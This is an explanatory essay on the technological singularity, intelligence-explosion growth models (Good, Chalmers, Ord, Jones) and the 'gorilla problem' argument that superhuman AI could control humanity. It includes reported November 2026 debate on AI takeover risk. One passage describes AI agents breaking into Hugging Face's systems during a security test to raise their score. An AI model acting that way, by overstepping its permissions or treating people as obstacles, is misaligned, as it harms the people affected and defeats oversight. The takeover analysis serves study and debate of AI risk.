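# The singularity, superhuman intelligence and the argument from human dominance over other species

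## What the singularity and the argument from human dominance claim

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period of extreme technological change. Depending on the definition, it involves runaway growth, a future that can't be predicted, or changes that make human life unrecognizable. Most recent versions attribute it to artificial intelligence, in particular to AI systems that research and build better AI systems, which are then better at that research. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and the rapid rise in machine intelligence it might produce is called an intelligence explosion. The usual end point is superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

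The argument from human dominance is a separate argument, based on humans' power over other animals. Humans decide whether chimpanzees and gorillas keep their forests, and these apes have no similar power over humans. If the reason is that humans are more intelligent, then machines more intelligent than humans might come to decide what happens to people.

The intelligence explosion and the argument from human dominance are separate claims, though writers on AI often treat them as one. The first is about how fast machine ability will grow, while the second is about the consequences of a large gap in ability, however long it took to open. If machines took fifty years of ordinary engineering to become superintelligent, there would have been no explosion, but the question of whether humans or machines are in control would remain.

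Intelligence here means the ability to learn, reason and choose actions that achieve goals across many kinds of task. Control means the power to decide what happens to others and to resources, whatever its source. This definition leaves the source open because people dispute whether human control comes from intelligence.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

The earliest use of the word in this setting concerns accelerating change. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress that kept speeding up and seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The wording is Ulam's paraphrase. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted it and observed that von Neumann still seemed to have normal progress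 in mind, with no superhuman intellect involved. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* belongs mostly to this tradition. Kurzweil extrapolated exponential trends in computing and other technologies to a period, which he put around 2045, when change would be so fast and so deep that it would transform human life irreversibly. AI plays a large part in his account, but steady exponential growth carries the argument. (An exponential curve never reaches infinity at any date, so Kurzweil's singularity is not a mathematical singularity, a point in time at which a quantity in a model goes to infinity.)

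The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good, which Vinge reproduces. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

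Most of Good's argument before the last step follows from his definition, since a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual task also beats everyone at designing machines. But the definition doesn't show that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A machine could be better than its makers at designing a successor while each further improvement was still harder than the one before, in which case progress would continue but slow down. Determining whether improvements come faster or slower with each round requires growth equations and measurement. Good's starting condition was also stronger than necessary. The loop could begin with systems that only match good AI researchers, provided they do the whole job, and this weaker condition is the one AI companies now discuss. Good also wrongly thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before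 the year 2000.

Vinge gave the word its third meaning, the failure of prediction. In a short magazine piece of 1983, he compared the arrival of intelligences greater than ours to the centre of a black hole, which existing models cannot describe. In his 1993 essay, he called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", because people cannot foresee what minds better than their own will do. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come through computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biological improvement of the human brain.

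Any one of these can happen without the others. Technology could keep accelerating for decades under human direction. An intelligence explosion could follow a course that forecasters had roughly predicted. Prediction could fail after a single large step to superhuman ability, without an intelligence explosion. The evidence for each is different, so it is fair to ask people who say the singularity has arrived which one they mean.

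### From Turing's pigs to Russell's gorillas

The comparison with other species predates the idea of an intelligence explosion. Turing gave two radio talks on thinking machines in or about 1951, and they differ on what such machines would mean for people. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), which the BBC broadcast that May, he supposed that a machine might think more intelligently than people do, and he expected humiliation more than subjection. Even if people stayed in charge, say by cutting the electricity whenever it mattered, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He compared this to the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede us, which nobody worries about because they have shown so little sign of getting more intelligent. He thought the danger from machines was much closer, and that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand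 years.

The animals in that passage play the same role as the machines, as possible successors to humanity, and Turing drew no lesson from the way people treat them. He went further on control in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a discussion programme made in Manchester. He said that machines would not die, that they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, and that at some stage we should expect them "to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing thus reached the conclusion of the argument from human dominance without using human dominance as a premise.

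Vinge complained that Good had foreseen runaway machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence. Vinge reasoned that humans are not "the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees", and that a machine of the kind Good had in mind would not be our tool either. Read strictly, this denies only that the less intelligent party controls the more intelligent one. It does not follow that the more intelligent party controls the less intelligent one, since people, for example, mostly do not try to control robins.

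In the same essay, Vinge also used animals as a model of acceleration. Other animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can run what-ifs in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection does. Machines that ran those simulations faster still would open a gap with our past as wide as the one between us and "the lower animals". This comparison is about speed and doesn't address power, so the case for an intelligence explosion is separate from the case for losing control.

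The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the stronger claim about power in the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans would likewise depend on what a machine superintelligence did. He added that humans have an advantage gorillas lacked, because humans get to build the superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the comparison its common name, the "gorilla problem", in *Human Compatible* (2019). He used the name for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains machines much more intelligent than they are. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, called his version the "second species argument" in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). He argued that intelligence gives humans control through complex societies and advanced technology.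 If machines became better than people at the tasks that maintain this control, and did not want to obey, they could leave humanity as only the second most powerful species on Earth.

### The argument as premises

Stripped of the particular animals, the argument runs as follows.

1. Humans control what happens to chimpanzees, gorillas and the other apes.
2. Humans have this control because they are more intelligent than other apes.
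3. AI systems will exceed human intelligence by a margin comparable to the one between humans and other apes.
4. So AI systems could control what happens to humans.

Humans control other apes as a population, so one unarmed person in a forest does not control a gorilla. Human control works through rifles, logging companies, park boundaries and governments, most of which no single person could have produced. Anyone who applies the comparison to AI has to say whether the human population corresponds to one very capable system or to many systems with tools, money and some way of working together.

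Critics most often attack the claim that intelligence caused human dominance, and their alternatives include accumulated culture, cooperation and sheer numbers. Even if intelligence did give humans control over other apes, the conclusion follows only if it would have the same effect in a machine. Humans had hands and many thousands of years in which to gain control through their intelligence, whereas an AI system begins inside data centres that people own and can, for now, switch off.

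Nobody has a scale that covers chimpanzees, people and computer programs, so calling the margin "comparable" is a judgement. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind, and asked whether a thousand years of life as a dog would add up to any human insight. If humans differ from chimpanzees in kind, speeding up a human-level system may not be enough to produce a comparable gap. Vinge still thought speed could be enough for control, arguing that a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers would eventually talk himself free.

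An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves, is one way machines might get far enough ahead of people for the argument from human dominance to apply. Human researchers could also keep making better systems until the gap was just as large. Companies could run millions of copies of a system only slightly better than a good professional, at many times human speed, and together the copies might exceed any human organisation. Vinge's networks and brain interfaces would be further routes, though some of the resulting superior minds would be partly human. An explosion would have its largest effect on timing. In a fast takeoff, where AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in days or weeks, people would have little chance to notice a loss of control and correct it. In a slow takeoff, lasting years, they would have many chances. An explosion could also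 fail to produce the broad superiority the argument assumes, if the systems became superb at AI research but stayed mediocre at persuasion, logistics or war.

The conclusion that a superhuman intelligence could control humanity does not imply that it would harm us. People control the fate of gorillas, and they have both cleared gorillas' forests and set up reserves for them, usually with no feeling about gorillas either way. Vinge made the same observation when he asked how bad a post-human world might be and told his readers to think of the different ways people relate to animals. He recalled Good's proposed rule, to treat your inferiors as you would wish your superiors to treat you, and admitted that most of his friends did not believe in it.

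The conclusion that AI control would harm humans requires a further premise, that the AI systems' goals will conflict with human interests or leave them out. Goals also affect whether AI systems take control at all, since a system able to do so might have no reason to. Ngo's version therefore has separate steps on whether superintelligent systems would pursue large-scale goals of their own and whether those goals would be misaligned with ours. The comparison with gorillas alone contains neither step, and people who find it persuasive often assume both without saying so.

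### The claims in November 2026

Within two weeks in November 2026, several prominent people in AI publicly made one or both claims, some in response to a mathematical announcement. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) treated the problem as solved. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* called it still unsolved and credited an unreleased Claude model with a smaller result, which two mathematicians had examined, that improved a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Infobae's *Automatizar toda la investigación en IA* (2026) reported that mathematicians had not yet validated the proof as of 24 November.

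On 22 November, Elon Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity," as quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. He named no model and offered no evidence in the post. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, answered the same day. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), LeCun pointed out that no car yet drives itself in all conditions, although most seventeen-year-olds learn to drive in about twenty hours, and that robots cannot match what an untrained eight-year-old can do.

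LeCun and Musk were arguing about slightly different things. LeCun's examples are good evidence against machine intelligence as broad as a child's. They are weaker evidence against superintelligence in the usual sense, which concerns intellectual work, since a system could outdo every mathematician and still be a poor driver. But the gap between evidence and conclusion is larger in Musk's post. A correct proof would show extraordinary ability in one field, with an expert working alongside the machine. It would not establish a singularity in Good's sense, which requires AI systems to improve their successors at a growing rate, or in Vinge's, which requires forecasting to break down.

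Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, supplied the missing step. He wrote on the same day that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so if a model can help with the hypothesis, a lack of intelligence no longer stops it from doing AI research. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation". He expected models to close those gaps, as they had in programming since late 2024, and then to automate AI research. His argument relies on a proof that nobody had checked, and it treats experimentation as a minor remaining obstacle. Experiments in AI research take computing power and time, and even a more intelligent researcher has to wait for the results.

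Wang then said he found it equally hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" and over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than humans in every field. The first worry depends on an intelligence explosion. The second depends only on how much smarter the machines are than humans, and would apply even if they had taken a century to get there (although "a thousand times smarter" doesn't specify a unit of measurement). Wang did not regard the outcome as settled. He called it lazy for people in his industry to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that safety is the only problem left.

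Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, had made the fullest case two weeks earlier, in three lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November, part of a series named after Geoffrey Hinton. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, by which he meant that AI systems would "call the shots in the same sense that humans today call the shots" on Earth, according to the transcript in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026) quotes him describing AI as "a second species which vastly outnumbers and outsmarts humans". That description adds numbers to intelligence, the usual explanation for human dominance. Humans vastly outnumber gorillas too, so the comparison with animals cannot by itself show how much of that dominance is due to numbers.

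In the lectures, Christiano gave recursive self-improvement as the reason for urgency. He argued that AI had brought a surge of results in mathematics during October and asked what would follow if the same happened in machine learning. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he granted that machine learning is messier and more short of computing power. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he put the chance of a sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from one half two months before, but had low confidence in the data. He said that no quantitative model of takeover existed and that any figure was a subjective opinion. He put the chance at about even if companies built AI as fast as they could, and hoped it was much lower because he did not expect them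 to. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, so by "high risk" he did not necessarily mean more likely than not.

Christiano offered evidence for harmful goals instead of assuming them. He cited an incident in July in which AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI security test. The agents' actions were aimed at getting a good score and had little to do with people. He feared that "future agents may end up treating humans as another obstacle". Gorillas are in much the same situation, because humans harm them while pursuing other goals. Hinton, who introduced Christiano, stated the premise about goals as "being intelligent and wanting what we want are two very different things".

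Hinton took the warning to the leaders of the European Union in Dublin on 13 November. Digi24's *„Nașul AI” îi va avertiza pe liderii UE*, citing The Telegraph, reports that around then he was also saying that people will not control a superintelligent AI and that it will control them. In 2025, according to Playtech's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” spune că relația omenirii cu AI-ul superinteligent va semăna*, which cites CNN, he had compared people facing superintelligence to a three-year-old whom an adult can bribe with sweets. But he named one exception in which the less intelligent party controls the more intelligent one, a baby and its mother. He wanted developers to give AI something like maternal instincts, and said he did not know how they could do it.

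## Mathematical models of an intelligence explosion

Good did not say whether each improvement would come faster or slower than the one before. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version of Good's argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an ordinary person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. He argued as follows.

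1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers qualified every line of his argument with "absent defeaters" because disasters could intervene, and people could decide not to build such systems or prevent others from building them. By "soon after" he meant within decades, so his argument allows for a slow takeoff.

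The explosion happens in the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers supported this step with a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% better than the one before, fifty generations give a machine more than a hundred times better than the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every machine still builds a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. So the argument depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next.

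### The growth equation

Most models of this feedback start from one equation for the speed of improvement:

dA/dt = k·A^r

Here A measures how capable or efficient AI systems are, dA/dt is how fast A is rising, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r describes the strength of the feedback. When r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of improvement, so growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. When r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, so growth is slower than exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. The doubling times then add up to a finite total, so A reaches infinity in a finite time, which is a mathematical singularity.

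The value of r comes from the economics of research. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model in which progress depends on the number of researchers and on how much they have already discovered:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers repeating one another's work and spending time coordinating. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers produce only about 52% more progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers is fixed, the percentage growth rate falls each time A doubles, by about 19% with β = 0.3 and about 43% with β = 0.8.

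A fixed human workforce therefore makes slower and slower percentage gains. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent models turn this into a possible explosion. If AI systems can do the research themselves, then L is the computing power available to run them, C, multiplied by their efficiency, A. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Putting C·A in place of L gives

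dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If C is constant, this is the growth equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. Then r exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra researchers more than make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

If A starts at 1 and k = 1 a year, then with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, r is 1.3 and A reaches infinity after 1/(r − 1) years, or about 3.3 years. Raising β to 0.8 lowers r to 0.8, and A then equals (1 + 0.2t)^5 after t years, which is finite at any time t.

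| Years | A with r = 1.3 | A with r = 1 | A with r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 21 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 2,154 | 20 | 10 |
| 3.33 | infinite | 28 | 13 |

The three curves are hard to tell apart in the first year, and real data are noisier than these. The predicted date of the singularity is also only as accurate as the estimate of k. With k = 0.1, the singularity arrives after 33 years. Even the slow case reaches 2,154 in about eighteen years.

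Many papers report the returns ratio, λ/β, instead of r. The ratio is above 1 exactly when r is above 1, so the two tests agree. In the example, it is 2 in the explosive case and 0.75 in the other. A ratio of 2 means that efficiency doubles twice each time the total research done so far doubles.

The derivation has a limitation that matters for Good's argument. A measures efficiency, so as it rises, the chips run more researchers of the same quality. Ord calls this a labour explosion and considers it a lower bound, because the AI systems could also put some of their effort into becoming more intelligent.

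### Growth that never reaches infinity

In the growth equation, A reaches infinity in finite time for any r above 1. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of using a power of A. He replaces A^r with an arbitrary function f(A), so the time needed to climb a small step dA is dA/f(A). Adding up those times from the starting level to infinity gives the time until the singularity. If the total is infinite, no singularity occurs.

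His main example is f(A) = A·log(A). Doubling A then more than doubles the speed of improvement, so A grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. A curve of this kind that starts at 2 reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 170 after two and 1.1 million after three. It could arise if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number rose, because researchers pick up a little from one another's work. Kurzweil also preferred this form. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, he said it was hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

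Taken alone, A·log(A) is a special case, and a little duplicated effort would push growth below it. But once a model includes the time that feedback takes, faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity becomes the normal case. The growth equation treats feedback as instantaneous, whereas an AI system has to be designed, trained and tested before it can work on its successor. Ord calls the time taken by one cycle of this feedback the generation time.

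If the generation time is fixed, only a finite number of generations occur before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. So A is finite at every date, however large the improvements become. For example, f(A) = A² produces a singularity in the continuous equation, but only doubly exponential growth in fixed steps. A also stays finite at every date if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some positive minimum.

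Ord's theorem gives the exact requirements. A has a singularity if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the philosopher whose paradoxes concern infinitely many steps in a finite time.
- The improvements add up to an unlimited total. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

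Doing very well on one condition can't compensate for failing the other. If successive generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, and there is no singularity even if every generation multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is about 100 years, and A passes every finite level within that time even if the generations add only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to it. So a singularity depends much more on shortening the generations than on increasing how much each one improves A.

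The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had described such a case in 1985. Suppose the speed of computers doubles every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research that makes them faster. Once speed doubles, the AI researchers also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The total time in years is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4, so infinitely many doublings occur within four years.

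Real chips would break this pattern, because each generation has needed more researchers and more money than the last, and a new production process takes time to set up. If no doubling can take less than three months, computers are 32 times faster after four years, whereas Solomonoff's sum gave infinite speed by then. From then on they get 16 times faster every year, so progress is still very fast even without a singularity.

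Ord gives the same warning about his own result. If AI sped research up by a constant factor of ten, the curve would keep its shape, but each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. He also considers growth of 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on. That pattern has no singularity, but A would be about 310 times its starting level after twelve months.

Delay plays a similar role in a different model, from Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which compares an AI loop to an epidemic. Burtsev defines a reproduction number as the gain that an improvement brings to later research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If this number is above 1, a small improvement grows over successive development cycles, and if it is below 1, the improvement dies away. However much research goes on in parallel, an improvement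 can grow in each cycle by at most a factor equal to the reproduction number. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, growth is limited to a factor of 1.5 every six months, and this limit can be raised only by shortening the cycle or strengthening the feedback, not by adding researchers or chips.

Burtsev's model also distinguishes fast progress from self-amplifying progress. A company that spends heavily can improve its systems quickly while its reproduction number stays below 1, and another company's number can pass 1 while its progress still looks ordinary. A steep benchmark curve is therefore weak evidence about whether progress is self-amplifying.

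### What the curve measures and where it stops

All of this assumes that A measures something definite. Ord raises two problems with using intelligence as the measure. People don't agree on what intelligence is, and even if they agreed on which of two systems was more intelligent, they would still need a scale to measure the difference. Progress that is exponential on one scale is linear on the logarithm of that scale.

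The choice of measure affects whether growth is exponential more than it affects whether there is a singularity. If a quantity reaches infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. But a singularity in one measure doesn't imply a singularity in another if only the first can rise without limit. Ord gives the example of a system's average time between mistakes, which goes to infinity as the system's reliability approaches 100%, even though the system has only stopped making mistakes on that kind of task.

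He thinks a widely used measure of AI progress behaves in much the same way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task in METR's tests, but it might still be poor at learning from few examples or at thinking of anything new. Unlimited computing power might not make a system superior at everything either, because recent progress has relied on training in which a program can check the answers, and many kinds of work have no such check.

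As far as Ord knows, no one in the field expects A to reach infinity in reality. He expects growth to run into limits, such as the physical limits of chips, missing training data, or the need for experiments that even a perfect reasoner would have to run. Some of these could stop growth long before AI approaches the greatest possible intelligence. The minimum generation time may limit growth first. One cycle of improvement takes decades if it means developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines, months if it means better training methods, and seconds if an AI system rewrites the software around a model. The fastest cycles affect only a small part of what makes AI research better, so their gains probably run out early.

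Ord thinks the most likely intelligence explosion would go through several phases. First, AI systems would replace people in the loop, and growth would speed up as the generation time fell. Once the generation time could fall no further, growth would become exponential, but much steeper than when people were in the loop. Finally, A would approach a ceiling and level off. The model with a singularity could describe the accelerating phase well, just as an exponential describes the early spread of a disease.

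His results also imply that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a future singularity, because that depends on how f(A) behaves as A keeps growing. Because the generation time matters so much, he suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

The philosopher David Thorstad challenged the growth assumptions in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that the idea of self-improving systems quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people needs very strong evidence, which Chalmers and Bostrom had not supplied. One of his main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

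Defenders reply that the models already include diminishing returns, as the parameter β. Chip density kept growing exponentially for decades because the industry kept hiring, and if AI systems were improving AI, the improvements would themselves supply the extra researchers. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't settle whether an intelligence explosion would happen. In these models, that depends on whether the returns ratio is above or below 1.

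Published estimates disagree on this question. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from past gains in AI software that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, and gave a range of 1 to 4 for the ratio. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compared this with estimates from other groups, which put the ratio at 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, starting at 1.07. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports the same spread of estimates above and below 1, and warns that the measures of research effort and its results are very imperfect.

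All these figures also come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms have historically depended on that growth, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the added computing power. The estimates don't support Good's word "unquestionably", but a range from just below 1 to nearly 2 doesn't justify dismissing an explosion either.

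Thorstad also argued that exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear gains at tasks such as chess. This objection depends heavily on the scale used to measure those gains. Chess programmers measure strength in Elo points, and Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds of winning. Every 400 points multiply those odds by ten, so a program that gains 400 points a decade improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds of winning. Nobody has shown which of the two is the closer measure of intelligence.

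His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If research needs many steps, the ones that nobody can speed up eventually limit its pace. Suppose training a model requires two consecutive processes that take fifty hours each, and AI reduces one of them to almost nothing. The total time falls by about half, and speeding up that process further makes almost no difference. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI research to have "growth spurts" for this reason. Improvement could reinforce itself for a while, then stall when the easily improved parts have little room for improvement left, and start again only if AI begins to help with the rest.

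Tadepalli built a model to test how serious the problem is. He objects to treating researchers as interchangeable, since that implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. So he separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, how much of that work it does per chip. If only efficiency improves, progress has to wait for the people doing the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same chips must cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

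An explosion with a fixed stock of chips needs returns ratios above 1 for both capability and efficiency. His central estimates are 3.45 and 1.07, respectively. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both ratios came out above 1 in 49% of the draws. He says this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence. The finding that efficiency had the lower ratio in 80% of draws is more robust. The rate of efficiency progress also accounts for more of the uncertainty than all his other inputs combined.

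The high figure for capability is based on METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and that the lengths of research tasks are distributed like those of 96 tasks in METR's tests. On those assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. If the remaining work is hard for some reason other than its length, such as the need to judge which problems are worth pursuing, the true figure would be lower.

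### Whether intelligence can improve itself in isolation

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to the idea of a mind that improves itself. He argued that intelligence is always adapted to particular problems and a particular environment, so a better brain would not help much by itself. A child raised among wild animals, for example, would not act like a modern adult. In Chollet's view, most of what people call their intelligence lies outside their heads, in language, books, tools and institutions. He concluded that no single AI would design a mind better than a human one, just as no single person could. He also argued that science, which already improves its own tools, makes roughly linear progress despite exponentially growing effort.

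Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had done much to popularise the idea of recursive self-improvement, published a reply that December. He accepted that no mind could be good at every conceivable problem, but argued that it only has to be good at the problems of the actual universe, which has much regular structure. Human brains evolved to handle prehistoric foraging life, but they can also build spacecraft. He also thought the child among animals was the wrong comparison. An AI system would have access to the environment people have already built, including their books and tools, and a chimpanzee in that environment doesn't become a scientist.

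Yudkowsky's reply shows that a better mind can do much more in the same environment, but not that it could keep improving alone. Chollet's point about civilisation has held up better on that question. Recent models mostly describe a whole research system. Burtsev, for example, includes laboratories, computers, tests and human researchers in the loop, and he shows that a group of companies that learn from one another can pass the threshold for self-amplification even if none would alone. Such a system could undergo an intelligence explosion without any one machine rewriting itself.

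Chollet's comparison with science is weaker than it looks, because scientists' brains have stayed nearly the same while their instruments improved, and the number of scientists has depended on population and budgets. In Jones's equation, this is the case in which L doesn't rise with A, whereas in an AI loop L would rise with A. The comparison does give a good reason to expect a large β, because ideas in science have quickly become harder to find.

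A milder version of Chollet's claim that ability is tied to particular problems also remains plausible. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones needed in the rest of the economy. In their model, the self-improvement loop can continue with the narrow abilities alone. AI could then become extremely good at making AI more efficient, and at similar tasks whose answers are easy to check, while its other abilities improved much more slowly.

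### Whether scarce computing power would stop the loop

The most active current dispute is about the chips that AI researchers need for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the shortage of computing power one of the strongest objections to an explosion driven by software alone. A laboratory with enough chips for a hundred experiments a month can't run more by adding a million AI researchers, although they may choose better experiments.

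Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model how the prospect of an explosion depends on whether researchers can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, a laboratory can make up for missing chips with more or better researchers, and the condition for an explosion is the usual one, λ larger than β. If it is below 1, the supply of chips limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require new ideas to get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu point out that progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers, which they find fairly implausible.

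They tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If the companies responded by shifting strongly towards computing, then computing and researchers are good substitutes. This approach gave an elasticity of 2.58, well above the threshold.

But if a useful experiment has to be close in size to the best current models, progress depends on how many such experiments a company can afford, and each one has become more expensive as models have grown. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

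The data can't show which of the two estimates is right. They cover only 27 company-years, and pay and staff numbers are partly guesswork. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of the computing used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the lower estimate, because it forces the number of possible large experiments to be constant. If the higher estimate came from a correct model, accounting for the size of the AI models should not have changed it, but it changed enormously.

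Eth and Davidson argued that AI systems could work around the shortage of computing power by finding better algorithms, which have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past and could keep doing so on the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, however, an algorithm that halves the computing needed for an experiment also lets a company train a model that is effectively twice as large, so an experiment close to the size of the best models needs as much computing as before. The more efficient algorithms then help only if small experiments are informative about large models. If AI researchers became better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests, computing would limit progress less, but nobody has measured how much better they could get.

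Even if research effort has a ceiling, that ceiling may be high. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, with equal weights for computing and labour and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited AI labour can at most double research effort. With an elasticity of 0.8, the ceiling is sixteen times the starting level. Both elasticities are below 1 and rule out a singularity under ordinary diminishing returns, but a sixteenfold increase could still compress years of work into a much shorter time.

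In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden used a model to inform their own estimates. They judged it about 60% likely that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten. The gap between the two probabilities reflects their expectation that the process would fizzle out.

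The number of chips also need not stay fixed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produced a singularity within six years. They found that bottlenecks did not overturn this result if automation advanced fast enough. That condition assumes much of what the critics doubt, and the singularity is a feature of the mathematical model. By Ord's theorem, a minimum time for each round of improvement would rule out a singularity, though this limit might take effect only after several years of very rapid change.

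Cunningham and colleagues calculated that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on an index combining many AI benchmarks made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate, from engineers' reports about their own work with AI, that the actual gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure and think the gain has been rising.

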